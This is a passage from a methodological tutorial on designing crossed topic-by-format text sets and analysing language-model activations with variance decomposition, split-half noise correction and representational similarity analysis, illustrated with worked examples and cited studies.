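The style embedding model still represented some content. Wibisono and Wang tested it on simple reviews of food and drink, in which each kind of item was equally likely to receive positive or negative adjectives. A classifier given only the style embeddings could tell food from drink with 97% accuracy. GPT-4's pairs may not be the cause, since the embedding model already represented content before this training. But the result suggests that well-matched pairs aren't enough by themselves to produce a representation free of content.

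Wibisono and Wang also tried to separate content from style in 20,000 news headlines. For each headline, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote one version that kept the content but changed the style, and another that kept the style but changed the topic to universities. The researchers trained a model on these to split a headline's embedding into a content part and a style part. The style part mostly captured grammatical structure. When they combined the content of "West Australians boast about their abundance of lettuce" with the style of a headline about flights to Vietnam, they got "Australia unleashes savagery on outdoor vegetarians".

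The cause was probably the prompt for same-style headlines, which required Llama to strictly preserve grammatical structure. "Style" therefore meant grammatical structure in the training data, and the finding doesn't show that style can never be more than that. A researcher who asks for "the same text as a letter" should specify what makes a text a letter, or the rewriting model may add only the most obvious feature.

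A similar method worked on the food and drink reviews, where every kind of item occurred with both kinds of adjective. A classifier that used the style part to predict whether a review was about food or drink had 52% accuracy, about the same as guessing.

Rewriting can also add content that nobody requested. When Devbunova had a model turn users' messages into test questions, some of the results included an answer. Her probe labelled 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before she removed these answers, and 94–95% afterwards. The answers had hidden much of the effect of format. She also had to leave out messages that didn't fit any test format, so the rewritten cell contained only part of the original content. A researcher can avoid this by starting with content that suits all the formats.

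Using a model to rewrite only some of the cells creates another problem, because only those texts will have the model's style. Putting every text, even those already in the right format, through the same model avoids this.

A researcher can avoid artificial prose by drawing natural documents from a labelled web corpus, with five pages for each combination of topic and format. But rare combinations are hard to find. If a topic makes up 3% of pages and a format 0.6%, then 100,000 pages will contain about 18 with both if the two are independent, and fewer if writers tend to avoid the combination. These pages may all come from one website. The facts also won't match across formats, because hardly anyone publishes the same instructions as a letter, an FAQ and a forum post. And the model may have seen some of the pages during training, which could affect its activations.

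The sources work well together because these weaknesses are different enough. A specification can set the facts, a language model can write them up in varied prose, and natural documents can provide a separate test of the results.

### Differences that remain after crossing

Even in a crossed set, other properties can change along with the format, most obviously length. Devbunova's benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, and the original chat messages had a median of 113. She divided the benchmark questions into 30 bands by length and drew as many chat messages from each band as it had questions, which made the two length distributions nearly equal.

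Researchers who write their own texts can set the length directly, and they should count tokens, not characters. In one of Shu's experiments, every test sentence had exactly 15 tokens. Longer texts may need padding to reach an exact length, which adds another difference between them. Letting the length range from, say, 80 to 160 tokens within every cell is often better, so that length doesn't vary with format.

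Vocabulary is harder to control because a text about cooking needs some cooking words. Researchers can at least choose cooking texts that share few words, such as one about poaching an egg and one about sharpening a knife. If their activations are still similar, shared words are a less likely explanation.

Language should either stay the same throughout or be a separate factor. If the letters are in French and the steps are in English, nearly every token differs between them, and an effect of French will look like an effect of the letter format.

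Key facts also appear in different places in different formats. A letter may open with pleasantries, while an FAQ often gives the main point in its first answer. Position can affect activations. In Shu's experiments, when either of two conflicting facts could determine the answer, the contributions from their positions were greater for the later one. A Latin square can spread the positions of the key fact evenly across topics and formats.

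Texts in different formats also end differently, which matters for studies that use only the last token's activation. That activation reflects both the token itself and the model's prediction of what comes next, so it could differ greatly between two formats even if the model represented the rest of the texts in the same way.

One remedy is to end every text with the same phrase and record the activation at its last token. Guda's example prompts all end with "Final answer:", so any difference between activations at the colon must come from the earlier text. But this phrase prepares the model to answer, so the activation may mostly reflect the answer it is about to give, and two unrelated questions with the answer "Yes" could produce similar activations. The phrase would also be odd after a letter to Anna. A neutral line such as "End of text." is safer for comparing formats, though it too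 may be more natural after some formats than others.

Averaging activations over all the tokens reduces the influence of the ending, but it gives more weight to anything that takes up many tokens, such as a long greeting or a row of digits and punctuation. A third option is to average only over the words that all versions share, such as "melt the butter". Their activations can still carry information about the greeting or number before them, and so about the format, but not about the sign-off, because tokens can't attend to later ones.

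No single way of summarizing a text's activations is right for every study, so it is sensible to try more than one. Noël reached the same conclusion with both methods tested, as the similarity between directions from different framings was 0.37 when averaging activations and 0.35 when using the last token.

### Checking the texts

A simple program can do some of the checks, such as confirming that a passage meant to be the same in two versions matches character for character. Noël added this check after a change in invisible line-ending characters altered one of the results.

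Human raters can confirm that each text has its intended topic and format. They should see the texts in random order, without the intended labels. For StyleDistance, ten graduate students judged each example, and their judgements matched the intended labels 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their agreement with one another was only 0.55, where 0 is chance. Barrett and colleagues found about the same agreement on the genre of natural sentences, even though GPT-4 had written the StyleDistance examples to show a specific feature. Humour and sarcasm are probably harder to judge than whether a text is a letter, but a researcher should still measure how well the raters agree.

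Raters should also check that the versions of an item contain the same facts. Patel and colleagues measured similarity in meaning automatically, and their pairs scored 0.88, the same as an existing set of natural pairs. This kind of measure is useful for finding gross failures, but it might well miss a change from 50 grams of butter to 500, which a person with the specification would notice.

A classifier trained on other texts can provide another blind check of each text's topic and format. For example, the researcher could apply the web-page classifiers of Wettig and colleagues and examine the texts that receive the wrong label. Deleting all of these texts would bias the set toward stereotypical examples of each cell. Rewriting the faulty texts and keeping the merely unusual ones would bias it less.

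A word-count baseline shows how well a classifier can do using only how often each word occurs in a text. Noël trained such a classifier on a widely used set of 400 prompts for studying whether models recognise tests. With 725 word features, it scored 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier using only text length scored 0.595. Words like "choice" pointed to a test and words like "write" to ordinary use. A probe on activations could therefore score very highly on these prompts by detecting only vocabulary.

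In a crossed set, a high word-count score for topic is expected and does not disqualify the texts. It serves as the baseline for a classifier trained on activations. The fairest comparison is to train both classifiers on some formats and test them on another, where the template words no longer help. All versions of an item must stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise, a classifier could recognise the white sauce item from having seen its letter version in training, and appear to have learned about cooking. Shu took the same precaution with names, using entirely different ones for training and testing.

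### Unnatural combinations

Some combinations of topic and format, such as a legal contract about soup, hardly ever occur, which is a serious objection to crossed designs. If a model's activations for such a text are unusual, this may be because the combination is strange, and the result may reveal little about how the model represents ordinary contracts or soup recipes. The problem affects the interaction between topic and format most, but one very odd combination can also shift the main effects.

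The researcher can reduce the problem by choosing formats that suit every topic, and can measure what remains. A language model assigns a probability to every token in a text, given the tokens before it. The average surprise of a text with $n$ tokens is

$$s = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

A higher value means the text was less predictable to the model. Comparing raw values between formats is misleading because some formats are more predictable than others, whatever their topic. Noël raises this objection to an earlier comparison between multiple-choice questions and free-form text. The useful figure is the extra surprise from a particular combination of topic and format.

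Suppose the average surprise for texts about cooking is 2.0 in numbered steps and 2.9 in a contract, and for texts about tax it is 2.2 in numbered steps and 2.5 in a contract. Switching from steps to a contract adds 0.9 for cooking but only 0.3 for tax. The extra 0.6 measures how badly cooking and contracts fit together. The researcher can repeat the analysis without the most surprising texts, or compare only texts with similar surprise. If the interaction in the activations disappears, the strangeness of the texts probably explains the interaction.

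This adjustment can remove too much. A model that has learned which formats usually go with which topics may represent that knowledge in its activations, and the same knowledge affects surprise. An interaction that varies with surprise is therefore not necessarily an artefact, and it is best to report results with and without the adjustment. Average surprise can also hide a single word with a very high value, so the researcher should check individual tokens in the cells with the most unusual pairings of topic and format.

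The other safeguard is a set of natural documents kept out of the main analysis. If a direction separates letters from numbered steps in the texts written for the set, it should also separate real letters from real instructions. StyleDistance includes such a test. Patel and colleagues trained one version of their model only on sentences generated by GPT-4 and another on an equal mix of these and natural text. When tested on matching real sentences by style, the first version averaged 0.76 and the mixed version 0.87. Most of what the first version had learned carried over, but it scored only 0.63 on emoji use, compared with 0.99 for the mixed version. A test on more synthetic sentences might not have exposed that gap.

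Guda's results also differed between controlled and freer texts. In the instruction-tuned models, the main differences among the 224 factorial prompts occupied about four dimensions, while those among 96 story openings with no factorial structure occupied about 14. The number for the factorial prompts is low largely because the set of prompts is narrow, so a researcher who had only those prompts might wrongly conclude that these models use very few dimensions to tell texts apart.

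Researchers can't check the rarest cells against natural documents, because hardly any exist for those cells. If an interaction appears only in contracts about soup, they have to rely on the measure of surprise or replace the contract with a format that people use for recipes.

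## Dividing activation variance between topic, format and their interaction

After running a crossed set of texts through a model, the researcher averages the activation vectors within each cell, separately for each layer. An analysis of variance (ANOVA) then splits the differences among the cell averages into a part that varies with topic, a part that varies with format, and a part specific to certain combinations of the two.

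### Splitting a cell average into four vectors

Let $M(t,f)$ be the average activation for topic $t$ in format $f$. The analysis writes it as a sum of four vectors:

$$M(t,f) = \mu + \alpha(t) + \beta(f) + \gamma(t,f)$$

The grand mean $\mu$ is the average of all the cells. The topic effect $\alpha(t)$ is the average of topic $t$'s cells minus $\mu$, and the format effect $\beta(f)$ is the average of format $f$'s cells minus $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma(t,f)$ is the cell's average minus the other three terms, so the four terms add up exactly to the cell's average for any set of activations.

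Statisticians usually apply ANOVA to a single measurement, but it also works for vectors, because averaging and subtraction work on each dimension separately. Neuroscientists already use it this way. *Gesture encoding in human left precentral gyrus neuronal ensembles* splits neural responses by time, gesture and hand. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* introduces a way to find a few directions that show such parts clearly.

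In the earlier two-number example, cooking contributed (1, 0) and numbered steps (0, 2), with no interaction. Here is a version that has one.

| | Numbered steps | Letter | Topic average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooking** | (1.5, 2.5) | (0.5, −2.5) | (1, 0) |
| **Tax** | (−1.5, 1.5) | (−0.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) |
| **Format average** | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | (0, 0) |

The grand mean is (0, 0), so the averages in the margins are also the topic and format effects. Each topic effect is half as long as the difference between the two topics, because it is measured from their midpoint. For cooking in numbered steps, the two effects add up to (1, 2), but the cell average is (1.5, 2.5), so the interaction is (0.5, 0.5). The interaction is the same for tax letters and is (−0.5, −0.5) in the other two cells.

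The squared length of a vector, which is the sum of its squared entries, is 1 for each topic effect, 4 for each format effect and 0.5 for each interaction vector. The total is 5.5, so the variance shares are 18% for topic, 73% for format and 9% for the interaction.

These shares divide only the variance among cell averages, leaving out differences between texts in the same cell. If the variance within cells, summed over all dimensions, is 8, the total variance is 13.5. Topic accounts for 7% of that total, format for 30%, the interaction for 4% and differences within cells for the remaining 59%. Both sets of shares are valid but measure different things, so a paper that reports "18%" should specify the denominator.

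### Why the squared lengths add up

Squared lengths do not usually add up when vectors do. Within a single cell,

$$\|M-\mu\|^2 = \|\alpha\|^2+\|\beta\|^2+\|\gamma\|^2+2\,\alpha\cdot\beta+2\,\alpha\cdot\gamma+2\,\beta\cdot\gamma$$

The dot product of two vectors, such as $\alpha\cdot\beta$, multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. For cooking in numbered steps, the last three terms add up to 3, so the squared length is 8.5 instead of 5.5. In the other cells they add up to 1, −1 and −3. These four sums average zero, so the average squared length is 1 + 4 + 0.5 = 5.5.

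The cross terms average to zero in every balanced design. The topic effects average to zero over the topics because each is a deviation from the grand mean, and the format effects average to zero over the formats for the same reason. Each topic is paired with each format equally often, so the average of $\alpha\cdot\beta$ is the dot product of these two averages, which is zero. Within any one topic, the interaction vectors average to zero over the formats, so the average of $\alpha\cdot\gamma$ is zero. Within any one format, they average to zero over the topics, so the average of $\beta\cdot\gamma$ is zero too.

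The squared lengths of the topic and format effects add up as long as the texts pair topics and formats evenly. The two effects don't have to be perpendicular in activation space, and could even lie along the same line. If the cells contain different numbers of texts, giving every cell average equal weight restores the balance.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, prove the same result for three factors. Each of their prompts described a conference scheduled between two months, such as January and March. It continued with "This is the same time as between" and a third month, such as May, and the model had to supply the fourth. Varying the three months independently takes 12³ = 1,728 prompts for each wording. They found that activations grow much longer with depth, mainly because of the grand mean. This is a good reason to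 compare shares between layers instead of raw squared lengths.

In a nested design, where each topic has its own formats, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ can't be separated. In the example above, they would merge into a single part of 4.5. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) applies this kind of split to models' responses. Each request has its own phrasings, produced by translating it through several languages and back into English, so the "articulation" share includes both any general effect of phrasing and any effect specific to one request.

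### What an interaction can consist of

In the example, switching from tax to cooking moves the activation by (3, 1) in numbered steps and by (1, −1) in letters. The two moves agree in the first dimension and disagree in the second, and their cosine similarity is 0.45. In any two-by-two table,

$$(\text{topic difference in steps})\cdot(\text{topic difference in letters}) = 4\left(\|\alpha\|^2-\|\gamma\|^2\right)$$

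Here the result is 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2. If the interaction is longer than the topic effect, the result is negative, and changing the topic moves activations in partly opposite directions in the two formats.

Shu found this in texts that gave two people's colours. At the middle layers of the three models, the effect of changing one person's colour pointed in partly opposite directions depending on the other person's colour, with cosine similarities between −0.26 and −0.82. For grammatical number, the similarities were between 0.59 and 0.98. A researcher who averaged over the second person's colour would have found only a small main effect of the first person's colour and might have concluded that these layers barely represent it.

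Some quantities can appear only in an interaction. In the conference prompts, the gap between the first two months depends on both of them, so neither month's main effect can contain it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of variation due to the interaction between those two months peaked at layer 15, and pairs of months with the same gap had similar interaction vectors. Around layers 17 and 18, the three-way interaction grew sharply and began to vary with the correct answer, which depends on all three months. Topic and format could interact in a similar way if, for example, a model represents a text's likely reader.

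A few cells can also produce most of an interaction. In one set of month prompts, the interaction vectors for the first two months had an average length of 7.4 when the months were the same and between 2.3 and 5.9 when they differed. Arora and colleagues left prompts with repeated months out of their main results for this reason. In a study of topic and format, listing the length of $\gamma$ for every cell would show whether one unusual combination, such as a contract about soup, accounts for much of the total interaction.

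The interaction may be quite orderly. The main effect of format moves every topic by the same vector, so if letters pull all the topics closer together or rotate their arrangement, that change is part of the interaction. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) separate these possibilities for changes of prompt. They gave six models the same texts or images after different instructions, and fitted increasingly flexible maps from the activations under one instruction to those under another. On new items, a uniform shift followed by a rotation with uniform scaling accounted for much of the change. In a two-way ANOVA, the shift would be a main effect, and the rotation and scaling would be part of the interaction.

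Without an interaction, three cells of a two-by-two table are enough to predict the fourth. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) defines an ideal case with no interaction for small models trained on sequences from hidden sources, such as loaded dice. In that case, with enough context, the activation becomes the sum of a mean, a vector for the source and a vector for the current token.

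Even a small interaction can cause a large error in such a prediction. In the example, adding the tax steps to the cooking letters and subtracting the cooking steps gives (−2.5, −3.5) for tax letters, but the true average is (−0.5, −1.5). The error is (2, 2), and its squared length of 8 exceeds the total variance of 5.5, although the interaction accounts for only 9% of that variance. The error is this large because the prediction combines the interaction vectors of three cells and leaves out the fourth cell's. A researcher who wants to add and subtract topics and formats as vectors therefore needs a much smaller interaction than one who wants to know which factor has the larger effect.

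### How noise inflates the shares

The worked example treats the cell averages as exact. In practice, each average comes from a handful of texts, and a different handful would give a slightly different average. This variation between texts in a cell adds noise to the averages. The model usually adds no noise, since the same text gives the same activations each time.

Noise makes squared lengths too large on average, because both positive and negative errors have positive squares. Suppose each of the four cells contains 4 texts, and the total variance within cells is again 8. The variance of a cell average is then 8/4 = 2. Each effect in a two-by-two table combines four cell averages with weights of one quarter, so its noise variance is 4 × 2/16 = 0.5. Noise therefore adds 0.5 to each effect's squared length on average.

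| | True squared length | Average estimate | True share | Share of average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Topic** | 1 | 1.5 | 18% | 21% |
| **Format** | 4 | 4.5 | 73% | 64% |
| **Interaction** | 0.5 | 1.0 | 9% | 14% |

The smallest part suffers most. The interaction doubles, while the format effect grows by an eighth.

Larger designs favour the interaction even more. With independent texts, the average increase is

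$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{N}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the total variance within cells, $N$ is the number of texts, and $d$ is the number of independent differences that belong to the effect. The plan for 120 texts has 5 such differences for topic, 3 for format and 15 for the interaction. If neither factor had any effect at all, the uncorrected shares would be about 22%, 13% and 65%, and the researcher might announce that the model represents mainly combinations of topic and format.

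That calculation assumes that every text has its own content. If the researcher writes each of 30 items in all four formats, the errors are no longer independent. An unusual cooking item affects all four cooking cells, so it shifts the topic average and mostly cancels out of the format and interaction estimates. Suppose 6 of the 8 units of variance come from differences between items and 2 from everything else. The average increases are then very different:

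| | Topic | Format | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **120 separate pieces of content** | 0.33 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| **30 items in four formats each** | 1.08 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Sharing items cuts the noise in the interaction estimate to a quarter but roughly triples the noise in the topic estimate. Sharing templates across topics inflates the format estimate in the same way.

When the texts are independent, the researcher can estimate the variance within cells and subtract the expected increase. Omega-squared, a standard measure for single numbers, makes this kind of correction. *SafetyRepro* (2026) reports both raw and corrected shares of the variance in language models' scores on safety benchmarks. It uses the raw shares for its main division between models and test settings because they sum to 100%. It uses the corrected shares to compare individual settings.

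To estimate the noise, a researcher needs more than one text for each combination of topic and format. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested 230 facts in six question formats and used ten paraphrases of each format to estimate the variation within each combination. The interaction between fact and format explained 23% of the variance in the log-probability that the final OLMo-3-7B model gave to the right answer. This result concerns the model's output, not its activations, but it indicates that how well a model recalls a fact depends partly on the pairing of fact and question format.

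### The split-half correction

Another remedy is to divide the texts in every cell into two halves and decompose each half separately. This gives two estimates of each interaction vector, $\hat\gamma_1 = \gamma + \varepsilon_1$ and $\hat\gamma_2 = \gamma + \varepsilon_2$, where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are the errors. Instead of squaring one estimate, the researcher takes the dot product of the two:

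$$\hat\gamma_1\cdot\hat\gamma_2 = \|\gamma\|^2 + \gamma\cdot\varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_1\cdot\gamma + \varepsilon_1\cdot\varepsilon_2$$

The errors come from different texts and are as likely to point one way as another, so the last three terms average to zero. Squaring one estimate would leave $\varepsilon_1\cdot\varepsilon_1$, which is never negative and so would not average to zero. With two texts per cell in each half, the squared interaction in the example would average 1.5, while the dot product would average the correct 0.5. The same method corrects the topic and format effects.

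The halves must not share any source of noise. As with training and test data, all versions of an item must go in the same half; otherwise the topic effect stays inflated. In the 120-text plan, the researcher can put items 1 and 2 of every topic in one half and items 3 to 5 in the other. This also keeps each template in one half, because each template goes with one item number. The halves need not be equal in size, and averaging over many splits reduces the influence of any one split.

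A corrected squared length can be negative when the true value is near zero. Researchers should keep these negative values when they average over splits or layers. Replacing them with zero would reduce only the negative errors, so the average would again be biased upward.

In *Searchlight-based multi-voxel pattern analysis of fMRI by cross-validated MANOVA*, Allefeld and Haynes (2014) developed a similar correction for brain scans, which combines the effect estimated from one scanning run with the effect estimated from the others. They argue that such measures are better than classification accuracy for many scientific questions. Accuracy depends on the classifier and the amount of training data, and it stops rising once two groups are far enough apart. Classifiers also can't directly measure an interaction, which is a difference between differences.

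Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, tested the split-half method by running the analysis 252,000 times on artificial representations with known components. When the true interaction share was 10%, the median estimate was 10.1% with noise variance equal to the variance between cells, and 10.0% with noise variance fifty times larger.

After the correction, the estimate is unbiased but still noisy. When Houghton and colleagues set the interaction to zero, one run in twenty still gave an estimated share above 6.4% with 10 observations per cell, above 3.1% with 24, and above 0.8% with 100. A small interaction estimated from a few texts per cell may therefore be due to chance, so the estimate needs an interval or a permutation test.

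### When a few dimensions dominate

The squared length of an activation is a sum over thousands of dimensions, but Houghton and colleagues note that transformers have a few "rogue" dimensions with much larger means and variances than the rest. Subtracting the grand mean removes the large means but leaves the large variances.

Suppose a model's activations have 1,000 dimensions. In 999 of them, topic contributes 0.03 to the variance and format contributes 0.01. In the last, topic contributes nothing and format contributes 60. Ignoring the interaction and noise, the totals are about 30 for topic and 70 for format. Format therefore appears to matter more than twice as much as topic, although topic contributes three times as much variance as format in all but one dimension.

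To standardise the activations, the researcher divides each dimension by its standard deviation, which gives every dimension a variance of 1. In this example, topic then accounts for 75% of the variance and format for 25%.

Raw shares measure how much each factor contributes to the distances between activations as the model produces them, while standardised shares measure how much of the variance each factor accounts for in a typical dimension. If the large dimension strongly influences later layers, standardising understates the effect of format. If it has little effect on later layers, the raw shares exaggerate the effect of format. Variance alone can't show which is true. Standardising also enlarges dimensions that hardly vary, and their small differences may be mostly noise.

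A researcher can also measure effects relative to the variation within cells, as Allefeld and Haynes do. Their measure accounts for differences in scale and correlations between dimensions. But it requires inverting the noise covariance matrix, which describes how the within-cell errors in each pair of dimensions vary together. The 120-text plan has only 96 independent differences within cells, far too few for a model with thousands of dimensions. The researcher would have to reduce the number of dimensions first or add assumptions about the matrix.

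The simplest approach is to report both raw and standardised shares. If they agree, the large dimensions aren't responsible for the result. If they disagree, the researcher can remove the largest dimensions one at a time and see when the shares change.

### An experiment with words and word classes

Houghton and colleagues provide the most detailed application of this decomposition so far, including the noise correction. They used the word in place of topic and its word class in place of format, and asked whether a model represents "walk" used as a verb simply as "walk" plus "verb", or adds something specific to the combination. The mathematics is the same, but the effect sizes they found may not carry over to whole texts.

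The researchers began with artificial languages, whose true structure they could control. Each language had 60 word forms, 4 classes and 400 contexts. Every form appeared 24 times in each class, in a different context each time. A formula added the effects of the form, the class, their interaction and the context, then converted the sum into a probability for each of 600 possible next tokens. The researchers varied the strength of all four effects and the number of directions the interaction could use.

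They then trained small neural networks to predict those probabilities and decomposed the activations of each network's single hidden layer, which had between 8 and 256 units. Some networks were linear, and others used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each combination was trained from five random starting points, for a total of 37,800 runs, and 99.6% of them reached a stable solution.

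The word effect was the strongest of the three at every layer width. Strengthening an effect in the language generally increased its share in the activations, but the two shares need not match. The share in the activations also depends on the network, since the interaction took up more of the representation in wider ReLU networks. The number of directions the interaction used in the language made little difference by itself.

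The most useful result for other studies is that ReLU networks often formed an interaction between topic and format even for languages that had none. At the widest layer, the interaction's median share of the variance was only 0.56%, but the interval around the estimate excluded zero in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The linear networks couldn't form an interaction, because a linear operation on a sum of topic and format effects gives another such sum.

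A single ReLU unit can create an interaction between inputs that are simply added together. Suppose the unit receives +1 or −1 from the word and +1 or −1 from the class. The four possible sums are 2, 0, 0 and −2, which contain no interaction. ReLU changes the −2 to 0, so the unit is active for only one combination, and the word, the class and the interaction each account for a third of the variance. Language models contain many nonlinear operations, so we should expect some interaction between topic and format even if nothing in the training data links the two. A nonzero interaction is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything special about a combination.

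Houghton and colleagues next analysed six pretrained models. Three were OPT models, with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on BabyLM, a corpus of about 100 million words chosen to resemble the language available to children. The other three were Pythia models, with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. From 41,095 English sentences, they selected 78 words that occurred at least ten times both as a noun and as a verb, and 49 nouns that occurred at least ten times both as a subject and as an object. They recorded the activation at each occurrence and standardised each dimension.

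At the final layer, the shares of the differences among cell averages were:

| | Word | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Noun or verb, BabyLM models** | 81.0–84.3% | 4.9–6.9% | 9.9–12.6% |
| **Noun or verb, Pythia models** | 65.6–68.8% | 7.7–9.5% | 23.5–24.8% |
| **Subject or object, BabyLM models** | 89.0–90.3% | 3.9–5.0% | 4.7–6.7% |
| **Subject or object, Pythia models** | 82.8–83.8% | 7.4–7.8% | 8.8–9.4% |

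The interaction accounted for less than 1% of the variance at the input layer, before the models had used any context, and its share grew with depth. The final share was far larger than the 0.56% that arose when the artificial languages contained no interaction. But that 0.56% came from a network with one hidden layer, which doesn't reliably indicate how much interaction a model with 12 or 24 layers would form without any in its training data, so the comparison can't show how much of the final share reflects the data.

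The interaction was larger for nouns and verbs than for subjects and objects. Houghton and colleagues suggest that a word's part of speech may be more closely tied to the particular word than its grammatical role is. Changes of meaning may also contribute, since a word such as "book" refers to different things as a noun and as a verb, while a noun usually keeps its meaning whether it is a subject or an object. Researchers can largely avoid such changes of meaning by writing the same facts in every format.

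The shares depend heavily on the denominator. The word accounted for 19% to 38% of all the variation between occurrences, the class for 1% to 3%, and the interaction for 2% to 8%. The remaining 56% to 72% came from the contexts in which the words appeared.

Using raw instead of standardised activations changed the interaction's share for nouns and verbs by less than half a percentage point in every model. The class effect was more sensitive in Pythia, rising from 8.6% to 12.4% in the largest model. Shares also changed after the final linear step that turns activations into scores for the next token. In the BabyLM models, this step roughly doubled the share of the noun–verb difference, so a factor with a small share of the variance in activations can have a larger share of the variance in scores.

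The researchers also measured how much the parts overlap in direction. Less than 1% of the word effect lay along the class direction, so the two were nearly perpendicular. By contrast, 11% to 24% of the noun–verb interaction lay in the directions used by the word and class effects, several times more than expected by chance. This may be because some words have a larger noun–verb difference than others. The extra difference would lie along the class direction, but the decomposition would count it as an interaction.

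Much of the information about class lay outside the shared class direction. In the largest model of each family, Houghton and colleagues removed that direction from the activations and trained probes to distinguish different uses of the same word. The probes distinguished nouns from verbs with 90% accuracy in the BabyLM model and 94% in Pythia, and subjects from objects with 80% and 84%, where chance was 50%. Similarly, subtracting an average "letter" direction may not make activations independent of format, because information about what makes a tax letter different from other tax texts could remain.

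These models read from left to right, so the difference between two uses of "walk" must come from the words before it, such as "the" or "to". The researchers checked whether the interaction was just carried over from that context. They trained a linear map on other words to predict each activation from the one at the previous position. Its predictions accounted for 8% to 21% of the final-layer interaction, and a nonlinear map changed this by no more than 3 percentage points. Most of the interaction therefore seems to arise when the model combines the context with the particular word.

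### When topic and format are correlated

The shares add up only if topic and format are balanced. In documents collected from the web, some of the variance can be predicted from either label, because certain topics tend to occur with certain formats. Researchers handle this by fitting three models, which predict the activations from topic alone, from format alone and from both. They measure each fit by its $R^2$, the fraction of the variance it explains.

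Suppose $R^2$ is 0.30 for topic, 0.35 for format and 0.45 for both. Adding topic to a model that already has format raises $R^2$ from 0.35 to 0.45, so topic has a unique share of 0.10. Format's unique share is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. The shared part is what remains of the explained variance:

$$0.45 - 0.10 - 0.15 = 0.20$$

Topic and format together explain 0.45 of the variance, and the other 0.55 is unexplained. Some statistical methods assign the 0.20 that the two factors share to whichever factor is entered first. If topic is entered first, it gets 0.30 and format gets 0.15; if format is entered first, it gets 0.35 and topic gets 0.10. The model is the same either way, so a paper that reports only one order can make either factor look more important.

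The shared part can't be assigned to either factor because it can be the same size whether activations depend on topic or on format. In the earlier set with a 90/10 split between steps and letters, the correlation between topic and format is 0.8. If activations depend only on topic, format can still predict 0.8² = 64% of the variance, which is the shared part. The shared part is also 64% if activations depend only on format.

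More generally, suppose a two-by-two set has equal numbers of each topic and each format, and a correlation of $s$ between them. If there is no interaction or noise, the shared variance before dividing by the total is

$$s^2\left(\|\alpha\|^2+\|\beta\|^2\right)+2s\,\alpha\cdot\beta$$

Here $\alpha$ is the effect of cooking, and $\beta$ is the effect of numbered steps, the format that usually accompanies it. With the earlier effects of (1, 0) and (0, 2), the second term is zero. At a correlation of 0.8, topic's unique share is 7%, format's is 29%, and the shared part is 64%. At a correlation of 0.37, which corresponds to the association found across the web, the shared part falls to about 14%. In a balanced set, both $s$ and the shared part are zero.

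Shared variance can be negative. Suppose cooking and numbered steps shift an activation by equal amounts in opposite directions. The two effects then cancel in most texts in the 90/10 set, so topic and format each explain only 10% of the variance alone, but together they explain all of it. Each has a unique share of 90%, and the shared part is 10% + 10% − 100% = −80%. Shared variance therefore can't be read as the amount of information that both factors hold. With thousands of dimensions, negative values in some can also cancel positive values in others, so a total near zero doesn't prove that topic and format are independent.

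Negative values can also arise because researchers often calculate $R^2$ on texts that they didn't use to fit the model, where an additional predictor can make the predictions worse. Cheng and Kriegeskorte note that the increments in their analysis can be negative for this reason. Repeating the analysis on different divisions of the texts helps to show whether a negative value is stable or due to chance.

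Shared variance is easy to overinterpret. In *Mind the Gap*, Han, Cho and colleagues (2025) used features from Llama, which processes text, and Whisper, which processes sound, to predict the brain activity of three people listening to about 20 hours of podcasts. In most regions, the two sets of features shared most of the explained variance, and the part unique to sound was much smaller than the part unique to text. Han and colleagues attribute the shared variance to joint processing of sound and meaning. But a region that responded to only one of them could also produce a large shared part, because the sound of speech and its words go together in any recording. Their more cautious conclusion, that the two sets of features contain largely overlapping information, is easier to defend.

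If every cell has data, weighting the cell averages equally avoids most of the problem. The resulting shares no longer describe the original collection, in which topic and format vary together, but that is usually an advantage when studying how the model represents each factor. If some cells are empty, the most the researcher can estimate may be the variance unique to topic, the variance unique to format and the variance they share. The researcher should report all three instead of dividing the shared part between topic and format.

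## Comparing patterns of similarity between texts

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses the distances between pairs of texts instead of cell averages. It measures how well a hypothesis predicts which pairs are close together. For example, if a layer organises texts by topic, a letter about cooking should lie closer to a recipe in numbered steps than to a letter about tax.

The method comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed it in *Representational similarity analysis* as a way to compare brain scans, behaviour and computer models, which are hard to compare directly because a unit in a model has no obvious counterpart in a scan. They proposed making a table for each system of how differently it responds to the two stimuli in every pair, then comparing the tables. The idea drew on older psychological research on similarity.

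Dimensions also don't match between language models. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) studied eight models with between 3,072 and 5,120 dimensions. A table of similarities between the same 5,000 nouns has the same size for all of them. The researchers compared each model's activations with its answers in two word tasks. The patterns of similarity were much closer when the models chose the two words most related to a cue from a list of 16 than when they freely named five associations.

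### Measured and predicted distances

The first step is to calculate the distance between every pair of texts. The planned 120 texts give 120 × 119 / 2 = 7,140 pairs. These distances fill a dissimilarity matrix, a table with a row and a column for every text. The diagonal is all zeros and the two halves mirror each other, so the analysis uses only one half.

The researcher then writes each hypothesis's predictions as a matrix. The topic matrix has a 0 for every pair of texts on the same topic and a 1 for every other pair, and the format matrix does the same for format. In the 120-text plan, 1,140 pairs share a topic, 1,740 share a format, and 240 of these share both.

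The last step is to correlate the measured distances with each prediction. Researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank from smallest to largest. This suits a hypothesis that predicts which pairs should be closer but not by how much.

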